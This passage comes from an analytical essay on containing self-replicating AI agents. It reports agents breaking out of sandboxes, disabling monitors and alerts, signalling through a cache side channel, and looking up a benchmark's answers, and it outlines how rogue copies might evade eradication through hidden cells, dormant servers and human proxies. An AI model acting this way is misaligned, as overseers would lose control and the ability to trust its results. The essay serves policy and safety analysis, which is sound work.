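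In some of the successes, the early harm was easy to see. The Morris worm stopped people from working, and SARS put doctors in intensive care. By contrast, Conficker used little of a computer's power, so owners had no reason to clean their machines. Other responses succeeded before any harm was visible. The Californians acted against a seaweed before it had damaged anything there, and the United States banned CFC spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. In both cases, people trusted scientists' explanation of what would happen, and the first step was affordable.

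### Where the analogies fail

None of these dangers could read about the response and adapt to it on its own. The invasive seaweed in the Mediterranean was all one strain, and it did not react to the divers. Viruses evolve, but the first widespread COVID-19 variants took most of a year to appear. Conficker comes closest to an adaptive opponent because a person was rewriting it, and a new version appeared four days after the group's public announcement. Members also worried that the worm's author was reading their mailing list, which had grown to at least 300 people. A capable AI agent might respond within hours, and different copies might respond in different ways. Defenders would then need many remedies, whereas Conficker had required one repair and a list of addresses.

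COVID-19 was harder to contain than SARS partly because people often spread it before they had symptoms. An agent that behaves well until it has spread would pose the same problem. People could isolate every copy that caused trouble and still fail to stop the spread if most copies made others before doing anything suspicious.

An AI agent's need for hardware makes it easier to fight than any of the organisms or worms. Conficker could run on any unpatched Windows computer, and its remaining copies sat on machines whose owners neither knew nor cared that they were infected. An agent that runs its own large model needs expensive chips, which their owners usually watch closely. An agent that rents its machines also depends on suppliers, which gives defenders a small group of companies to work through, somewhat like the few that made CFCs. Small models weaken this advantage. If they could persist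 on neglected household devices, as Anthropic's tests suggested they might, removing them could be as slow as removing Conficker.

A useful agent might have paying customers who want it to keep running. *Caulerpa*, which aquarium owners liked, and CFCs, which earned money for manufacturers, are closer precedents in that respect than SARS, which almost nobody wanted to continue.

### Dangers that people stopped early

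Comparing famous cases probably makes institutions look slower than they are, because a danger that somebody stops in the first week rarely becomes famous. Suppose people stop 80 of 100 dangers in time, and later writers remember a tenth of the successes and nine-tenths of the failures. They will remember 8 successes and 18 failures, so failures will make up 69% of the remembered cases but only 20% of all cases. The Californian seaweed is an exception, a success that is well known largely because of what had happened in the Mediterranean.

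No one can prove that California needed to remove the seaweed early. The Mediterranean seaweed eventually declined without a campaign to remove it from the whole coast, and the Californian patches might have too. But the Californians couldn't have known in June 2000 whether they would, and by waiting to find out they would have lost their best chance of removing them.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. In 1976 a new influenza virus killed a soldier at an American army base, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. They acted early, in line with the lessons of this section, and vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine caused a rare paralysing illness in roughly one person in 100,000. The government stopped the programme within three months, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

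## How developers and governments reacted in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and people kept finding further incidents over the following months. AI companies and governments therefore had more evidence to act on than health officials had in 1976, when they had to decide what to do after a single death. The reactions in 2026 are only indirect evidence about whether people would respond to a replicating agent in time, because nobody has confirmed that an AI system has replicated and sustained itself outside a test. People were reacting to breakouts, which are easier to end because the weights stay on the developer's machines.

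| Response | Began | Ended | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | After the July attack | Case by case; some still stopped on 18 August | Only OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses some training of models meant for release | By 18 August | After two weeks | Only OpenAI |
| OpenAI delays its largest planned training run | By 18 August | 28 August | Only OpenAI |
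| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training | By 31 August | Training pause lasted several weeks | Only Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20–25 September | 1 October | Only OpenAI |
| The US and China agree to share information on AI dangers | Late September | No end date | No court |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | Still withheld on 18 November | Only OpenAI |
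| Six technology companies sign a White House accord | 29 September | No end date | No court |
| OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access | 1 October | When OpenAI thinks its safeguards are good enough | Only OpenAI |
| Anthropic restricts live internet access in internal evaluations | By 9 October | When Anthropic thinks its safeguards are reliable | Only Anthropic |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | Undecided | A court, if the state wins |

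### OpenAI's pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped all research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether that work could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

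The reasons for the pause were the July attack and early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the attack. A company without such a worrying model in development might therefore have done less after the same attack.

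The August pause was also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run ten days after the announcement.

The second pause followed a new breakout. On 20 September an agent in training had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web and cut it off from the live internet. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried and failed to query other search engines directly. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of search ability, and looked for the answer in a copy of the test's data. It also reached a public chatbot through a gap in the domain-name filtering. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*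 quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had assumed in its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, that the model could not reach the live internet.

OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised what the agent did.

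Accounts differ on how long the second pause lasted. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to pause to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites during the summer. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI counts from the day it stopped the affected run, in which case the wider pause would have lasted about six days.

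The public learned only on 23 October that training had restarted three weeks earlier. Until then, anyone relying on the September announcement would have thought OpenAI's most capable models were still idle. A government counting on such a pause to gain time would therefore need its own way to check that the pause was still in force.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra lasted longer than either pause. The company had planned to release the model in October, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the model as an example of those the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

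Holding back a finished product costs a company sales, so it is better evidence of seriousness than a short pause. It also protects the public from an agent that might exceed its instructions while working for a customer. But it does less to prevent an escape from OpenAI itself, because most of the agents that did the damage in July ran on a research model the company never meant to release.

### An hour to stop a run

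In June OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing a package server and let the test continue. The company has since changed how staff must respond to such an alert. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, software inspects a model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

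Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed one to stop it. The rule has most of what a trigger needs. If it works as described, OpenAI would stop an agent about an hour after its monitors first found a problem. In that time, even an agent that doubled every hour would only have gone from one copy to two.

That hour starts only when the monitors find something. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

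According to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general later pointed out that OpenAI had itself reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Such an agent could prevent the hour from starting.

Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored activity uses. A company with a fixed number of chips that monitored everything could therefore run about 17% fewer agents (1 − 1/1.2). OpenAI accepted that tradeoff a few weeks after a public embarrassment, but no outside rule requires it to keep doing so if a rival that monitors less begins to overtake it.

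### Training without the internet

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI had isolated from each other could communicate by changing the data in a processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load.

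OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and says that none of the routes to the internet was trivial for agents to exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out that a more capable agent could have done so with some effort. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored web pages instead.

Anthropic also restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations after a review of its models' behaviour. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that one model had used a flaw in a university's scientific tool to run commands on its server. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, which the police system flagged as spam. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal. It said that, in tests, its new blocking tools stopped all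 the cases it had found. This gives some reassurance about known methods, but less about new ones.

OpenAI will wait to restore internet access until better safeguards justify it, and Anthropic will wait until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Neither company has publicly defined its condition in measurable terms, and each will decide for itself when it has met that condition.

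OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, also proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. By November the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. They could help by making engineers state their assumptions, but OpenAI already had a safety case for the September run, and a central assumption in it was wrong.

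The company says it uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. Suppose one agent in 100 gets out of its sandbox and monitors miss one in 100 of these escapes. If the two failures are independent, one agent in 10,000 escapes unnoticed. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. With that many agents, the chance of at least one unnoticed escape would be 63%. The failures may well not be independent, since an agent that can take over a server may also be able to tamper with the monitors.

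Training offline makes replication harder because an agent without internet access cannot rent a server, download another model or send its weights anywhere. OpenAI's responses in late August also included tighter control of access to its model weights, which is the most direct protection against exfiltration.

These measures protect the public from agents that are still in training or testing. Agents that customers use have to work on the live internet, and OpenAI says it relies more on alignment and other controls at that stage. The measures also don't apply to open-weight models that somebody else runs. In the earlier growth model, the measures reduce *m*, the number of new copies that get loose each day. They don't lower the rate *r* at which loose copies spread or help anyone remove copies faster.

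### Calls to slow the whole industry

A company that pauses alone delays the most advanced AI only by its lead over competitors. If the nearest rival is one week behind, a two-week pause puts the rival in front and gives the world one extra week. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of AI, argued in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause." He wanted governments to stop companies from building superhuman autonomous systems at all.

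Some people in the industry agreed that pauses by individual companies were not enough. An employees' letter was titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too.

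In METR and Redwood's pilot review, outsiders found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems but could not say afterwards whether the company had fixed them. Evaluators who stayed on could check the fixes, and could also have told the public on 1 October that training had resumed. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish and cannot stop a training run could see a danger coming and still be unable to act on it.

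The second step, coordination, is harder to arrange without a government. Competitors who agree among themselves to delay their products might break competition law, and each would worry that another was training in secret. Amodei's first step could reduce that worry, since evaluators embedded at each company could confirm that it was keeping to the agreed pace. But the agreement would not cover companies that never joined or affect models whose weights are already public.

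### Talks, investigations and a lawsuit

In the same week as OpenAI's wider pause, President Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on keeping the technology safe. But Condon reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown. He told reporters after the meeting that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

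The two countries also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. If a self-copying agent spread from one country to the other, an early warning could save days. It would save more time if each side had already decided how to respond. Otherwise officials would still have to argue about whether the warning was true and whose companies had to switch off machines.

The White House accord, signed four days after that announcement, covers internal controls and outside auditors at the companies. It is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty. Auditors could find that a company guards its weights badly, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company improve.

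As first steps, Australia opened an inquiry and the European Union requested information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was also investigating AI companies, but its investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack. The reporting laws in California and New York predate the attack itself.

Investigations like these can lead to binding measures, though usually not quickly. The European Commission already has some of the necessary powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and it can fine a developer that refuses. These powers could work well against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not against one with published weights.

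California went further by suing OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November, 118 days after the company admitted responsibility for the July attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

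The state claims that OpenAI competed unfairly, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants the court to find that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

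The penalties alone might not change much. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. The total could be far higher, because courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled. An injunction would matter more, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and punish the company if it disobeyed.

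The complaint also describes how hard it is for a government to learn what happened. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general. It also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, which would have let them check their own systems without waiting for the state.

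The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the July attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that an alert from one of its own security tools led to the discovery. A trial could establish how much OpenAI's monitoring contributed, which would help people judge whether the company would notice the next case.

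OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out, a complaint that CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes. This is a fair point about who should have to change, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI tested its models carelessly. If California wins, the order will bind only OpenAI, though it will give competitors a strong hint about what courts might require of them.

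A lawsuit also needs a defendant. A court could order a developer to guard its weights better or hold the developer liable for the damage a copy did. But if a copy runs on hijacked computers and belongs to nobody, the court has no one to order to shut it down. The suit could make an escape less likely, but it is a poor model for dealing with one that has already happened.

### Building agents that copy themselves

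On 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the break-in, companies were invited in an official notice to submit proposals for the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme. Help Net Security reports that the programme's agents must work "with minimal human oversight", mainly on offensive missions. They would report back to the Army as little as possible and disguise any messages they had to send. Operators could set in advance what the agents attack and where.

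Many of these requirements would make a malfunction harder to deal with. If an agent rarely reports back, its operators will know little about where its copies are. An agent designed to hide from an enemy also hides from any uninvolved company whose network it enters. Experts warned that the agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target. Army Cyber Command did not answer questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

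The Army is not known to have such a weapon, but its plan calls for the agents to erase themselves when they finish, as a safeguard. That could work well, but it has to work in every copy. If an operation created 200 copies and each had a 1% chance of failing to erase itself, there would be an 87% chance that at least one remained. That copy might do nothing further, or it might keep looking for targets.

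The programme might also make an international ban on self-copying agents harder to negotiate, because a government that wants them for its own forces has a reason to resist a ban or insist on an exception. Other countries would then probably want the same exception, and investigators who found an unexplained copy would have to consider whether it belonged to an army.

Companies also kept publishing open-weight models while OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their security. Publishing weights is irreversible, unlike a pause or a cut in internet access.

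### How much to make of the response

The July attack exposed a limited amount of private data and injured nobody. Even so, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its best models, withheld a new one and took its frontier training offline, all within about three months. Anthropic restricted its own tests, and the leaders of the United States and China discussed the danger. NASA, by contrast, kept launching shuttles for more than four years after engineers first found damage to the booster seals.

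OpenAI also seems to have learned from July, when it took nine days to connect the intrusion at Hugging Face with its own agents. In September it apparently stopped the run responsible on the day of the breakout, and it told the public within a week. If companies can improve this much after an incident that did little damage, they may have several more chances to improve before something they cannot switch off gets loose.

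On the other hand, OpenAI, the company at fault, took most of these steps itself, chose their terms and decided when to end them. Its repairs also kept failing. In July, agents reached the internet again within a day of OpenAI resuming its tests. In August it announced stronger isolation, but in September another agent got out. OpenAI's own agents then found more ways through. The company told Condon that it expects to have to "hit pause" again.

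OpenAI has also been slow to disclose some incidents. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company did not reveal the hijacking while dealing with the fallout from the July attack. In September, OpenAI was working on rules for disclosing such incidents.

The optimistic evidence has a serious weakness when applied to replication, because nearly every fast response came from a company that controlled the machines its agents were running on. OpenAI could stop a run without asking anyone's permission or finding out who owned a server. It could not do that to a copy running elsewhere, so cloud companies, police forces and governments would have to stop it. The government response that came closest to a binding order took 118 days to reach a courtroom, whereas investigators in the earlier example of daily doubling had 8.3 days.

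That comparison is somewhat unfair to governments. A lawsuit is not an emergency measure, and California had no reason to move as fast as it would if copies were spreading. Police can seize a server in a day when they know where it is and have a warrant. Hugging Face also began defending itself before anyone told it whose agents had broken in. Other victims could likewise protect their own machines from a self-copying agent without knowing whose it was, but someone would still have to find the copies on machines whose owners had noticed nothing.

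## Whether loose copies could be shut down

If investigators found some of the machines running loose copies, and companies and governments agreed to remove the copies, they would face two tasks. Containment means stopping further spread and harm while copies may still exist, and eradication means removing every copy that could restart the spread. Nobody has had to attempt either against a self-copying AI agent, because nobody has confirmed that one has sustained itself outside a test. The evidence therefore consists of arguments, exercises and experience with simpler programs.

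Containment is easier because it doesn't require anyone to find each copy. Gruetzemacher suggests targeting what an advanced AI system needs to operate: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. If a cloud company suspends every account that looks suspicious, it may stop copies that no investigator had identified, but it may also suspend some innocent customers. Gruetzemacher accepts that a contained system may survive for a while, as long as it can't act freely.

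Copies that survive containment could multiply again once officials lift the restrictions. If five of 5,000 copies survive and again double daily, there will be about 5,000 of them ten days later. Even a very thorough search would probably miss some. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, they will miss ten on average, and the chance that they miss none is about one in 23,000.

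An agent could also prepare for a search. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a small program that watches the news for signs that people are relaxing the restrictions, then reassembles and restarts the model. Such an agent would first need access to very many devices, and it would run very slowly afterwards. A simpler version would need only one forgotten server, set to start a stored copy after six months.

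People could safely lift containment before the last copy is gone if they used the containment period to change the conditions that let the copies spread. In the earlier growth model, copies die out, however many there are at the start, if people remove them faster than they create new ones. Owners could repair the flaws the agent had used, and cloud companies could close the kinds of account it had opened. Repairs worked against the Morris worm because a repaired machine stayed clean, but they would work less well against an agent that could find new flaws. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until somebody has checked them. The surest method he mentions is to replace the networks and computers, but he doubts that anyone would do so unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's existence.

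### The case that some copies would always survive

Segerie argued that by the time anyone wanted to delete a capable open-weight model, it would already be on file-sharing networks, which store files on many users' computers and have no central server to shut down. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would therefore stop only the copies running there. He conceded that early agents with limited ability to adapt would probably be dumb enough for people to stop, if they disrupted society enough to provoke a response.

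Hjalmar Wijk, replying in the same 2024 discussion, focused on running copies. He assumed that the agents had money and asked whether anyone could stop them from turning it into working computers. They could recruit people to buy chips in shops, order others through intermediaries, or have someone set up a fake AI company to buy them. Another participant said they had rented three servers with eight H100 chips each the week before, without any identity check. Wijk argued that even if the United States and its allies confiscated gaming graphics cards, the agents could still get hardware if some other countries kept laxer rules, perhaps to attract AI specialists who disliked the strict ones.

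The agents would then need somewhere to put the chips. Wijk thought they could rent space in data centres whose operators ask few questions, which exist in many parts of the world, or fill ordinary office buildings with their own servers. They could divide into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security and way of working, so that one police raid wouldn't shut them all down. He pointed out that governments have found insurgent groups and hacker networks very hard to eliminate completely. If there were 100 independent cells and police had a 95% chance of finding each, the chance of finding them all would be about 0.6%.

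However, that kind of independence might be hard to maintain. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a method that exposed one cell might expose many. The agents would also mostly depend on people they paid, rather than on sympathisers like those who often shelter insurgents. Anyone they hired to collect a parcel or sign a lease could talk to the police.

Ngo replied that the more work the agents did, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. Wijk granted much of this, but held that agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down fully, even with a concerted effort. He thought that the world could deny rogue agents most of the chip supply and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and sellers became more careful. He did not claim that they could get even 5% of that supply, or enough to compete with a well-funded company.

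Ngo was mostly arguing about containment and Wijk about eradication, so both could be right. In the growth model, restricting the chip supply reduces *K*, the number of machines copies can use. Cutting *K* from 10,000 to 500 would reduce the permanent population in the earlier example from 5,000 copies to 250, without eradicating it.

### Large models and small ones

Wijk's argument is much stronger for small models than for large ones. He estimated that a model with ten terabytes of weights would need 20 servers with eight H100 chips each. Those 160 chips have 12.8 terabytes of memory, which leaves some for the work in progress. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion weights, ran on a single chip. The table assumes that each chip rents for one dollar an hour and that an eight-chip server draws about ten kilowatts.

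| | Wijk's ten-terabyte model | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for one copy | 160 | 1 |
| Electricity for one copy | About 200 kilowatts | About 1 kilowatt |
| Rent for one copy | $3,840 a day | $24 a day |
| Rent for 100 separate cells | $384,000 a day | $2,400 a day |

Chips alone would cost about $140 million a year for a hundred cells running the large model, and Ngo expected police to notice that kind of operation. Each cell would draw as much electricity as roughly 160 American homes. Many factories use more, so the electricity company might not be suspicious, but investigators could look for unexplained power use and cooling equipment. A copy of the small model needs less power than an electric heater, and a hundred copies would cost less to run than many small businesses.

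The easiest copies to hide are therefore the less capable ones, as long as small models lag behind large ones. That should limit the harm hidden copies could do.

The protection weakens as small models improve. On the first target in Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B made working copies more often than Claude Opus 4, a leading model from about a year earlier. Developers can also shrink large models to run on fewer chips.

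Governments could make large copies still harder to hide by tracking chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track high-end AI chips and build in ways to locate each one. This would answer part of Wijk's case, because a chip that moved from a registered company to an unknown office would attract attention. It would do little about chips that people had already bought, or about gaming cards that can run small models.

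### What people could switch off

Authorities' options range from closing one account to blacking out a region. The table lists who could order each one, what harm it would do, and which copies it would miss.

| Measure | Who could order it | Main cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking access to a model | Its developer, or a government with power over the developer | Customers lose a tool they rely on | Copies with their own weights |
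| Identity checks on buyers of computing power | Cloud and payment companies, or lawmakers | Delay and lost privacy for honest customers | Hijacked machines and accounts opened by human helpers |
| Isolating networks | Owners, network operators or national governments | From one firm's lost business to a national standstill | Dormant copies and copies abroad |
| Cutting power | Data-centre owners, grid operators or national governments | From one firm's lost business to deaths | Stored weights and machines with backup power |

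Revoking access is the quickest way to shut down a model that its developer still runs. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. According to the newsletter article *Agents Attack*, the order was based on users' nationality, and the department lifted it after 18 days. So a US agency can have a leading model shut down worldwide without waiting for a lawsuit.

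Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the main reaction to the order abroad as concern that the United States held a "kill switch" over AI models, which strengthened the case for countries to develop their own. If they do, a future American order will reach fewer models. Defenders may also need the models that a government wants to disable. *Agents Attack* reports that during the investigation at Hugging Face, commercial models refused to analyse files from the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

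Identity checks would work on copies that buy their own computing power. Banks in many countries already have to verify their customers, but there is no settled way to verify an agent or the person behind it. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reported in August that a 40-member industry body controlled the standard that agents use to spend money, while the US government had issued no rules. The same month, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the government had no unified system for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

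Work on such a system has begun. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments in February and received about 650 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the institute is still looking for basic requirements, such as how to tell agents from people and how to show who authorised an agent to act. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Estonia plans to give agents digital identities and that China has announced a common identity system for all agents. These systems could help a cloud company decide whom to serve. But a rogue agent could claim to be a person, and in Wijk's scenario people with real documents would make its purchases.

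Isolating a network is simple when one organisation owns it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), explains why it is harder otherwise. An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can stop them by itself. Once agents operate across public infrastructure, no central authority governs them, and the organisation that deployed them can no longer apply most of the controls.

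A national government can go further within its own borders. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access for about five days in 2011. A 1934 American law lets the president close communications facilities during war or a threat of war, although it is unclear how far this applies to the internet or to a danger that no foreign state has caused. No one has this power worldwide. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a global internet shutdown as a last resort. Interfering with the protocols that pass traffic between separate networks would be one way to attempt it, but according to the Ukrainian outlet 112.ua, Vermeer thinks the internet's many cables and built-in redundancy could make disconnection practically impossible.

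Gruetzemacher answers that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an AI system, though he expects the system would probably keep spreading. A shutdown would also hamper the defenders. During the Morris worm outbreak, sites that had disconnected from the network got the fixes late. Companies exchanging evidence about a self-copying agent would have the same difficulty unless they had already set up a separate way to communicate.

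Cutting the power to one data centre mainly harms its customers. A wider blackout could harm households before it affects the copies, because data centres usually have generators and most homes do not. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure could threaten life support equipment, and that the largest shutdowns could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Vermeer also examines setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a large area. A government could do this quickly and alone, but other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

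Vermeer's third option is to send specialised AI tools after the rogue system. One kind would hunt it down and delete it. Another, which he calls "digital vermin", would multiply until it used up the computing power the rogue system needed. Gruetzemacher objects that a hunter might need as much freedom as its target, which would leave people with a second system to control. He thinks such tools would be more useful for eradicating copies that other measures had already contained. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises Vermeer as concluding that none of his three options is reliable and that each could cause enormous damage.

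Vermeer chose those options to deal with an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. His conclusion has little bearing on the less drastic measures, which might be enough to shut down a few hundred copies on rented servers.

### Emergency plans

Researchers have started to write plans for such an emergency. RAND, an American research organisation, published several papers in 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, stronger safety cultures and systems that are secure by design. Those measures mostly help before an escape. According to Gruetzemacher, the paper also stresses coordination between the organisations that would have to respond. He describes a paper by Boudreaux and others at RAND as a first outline of the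 institutions a response would need. He considers a playbook by Stix and others at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems, the most thorough and specific plan so far.

Gruetzemacher's own framework, from May 2026, sorts emergencies by how drastic a response they justify.

| Class | What responders would do against a hostile AI system | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch it closely, isolate the affected systems, deploy other AI against it | Up to one data centre |
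| 1 | Shut down computing clusters, divide or close networks, coordinate with other countries | Significant limits on infrastructure |
| 2 | Shut down power and production | Widespread emergency shutdown, with catastrophic side effects |

He separates hostile systems from accidents, such as many agents reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene. Accidents call for circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge. A hostile system might adapt to each measure, so responders would escalate step by step and keep every restriction in place until they verified the threat was gone.

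Gruetzemacher calls a population of moderately capable copies spread over cloud servers and household devices an "ARA swarm". No single copy is sophisticated, but together they are hard to eradicate. He warns that Class 1 measures assume the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can control, and that a system running on consumer devices might not. He also expects a sharp jump between the classes. If shutting down one data centre is not enough, shutting down three probably won't be either, because the copies are likely in many more places. Responders might therefore run out of easy measures suddenly. His framework leaves out detection and verification, though responders would need both to know which class they were in.

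In a 2026 paper that Gruetzemacher cites, Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined gaps in how Britain's government would handle a loss of control over AI. Under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security. Several hundred copies doing odd jobs would probably not qualify.

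Hayum's CNAS report on sovereign agents is more concerned with the steps that come before an emergency. He makes eight recommendations, and Digi24 and Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* describe six:

- AI developers and government agencies should test for sovereign agents.
- They should build secure environments in which to study them.
- Government and industry should form a joint working group.
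- New laws should strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems.
- The United States should lead an international effort to limit the release of open-weight models.
- People who release sovereign agents should be liable for the harm the agents cause.

The fourth recommendation would do most against copies already loose, because it would make money and machines harder to get. Limits on open-weight models would come too late for those already published, but they could keep loose copies from getting better ones. Liability might deter the people Dean Ball met who intend to release such agents. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that American law still has essential gaps in who is liable for what agents do, especially for model developers. Hayum also wants the United States to prepare to limit what loose agents could do if prevention fails. This is close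 to Wijk's view that people could restrict the agents' scale even if they couldn't remove them all.

No government has publicly adopted a plan for removing a population of self-copying agents. China has come closest in one respect. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, epidemics and cyberattacks, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but it does not show that they have worked out how to find copies or which networks to close. CNAS (2025) judged that the American government's AI Action Plan left gaps in incident response and did not make clear who had authority to do what. By October 2026, Congress had not acted, so American states were drafting their own safeguards against agents that evade control (PYMNTS, *States Move to Rein in Rogue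 AI as Federal Guardrails Lag*, 2026).

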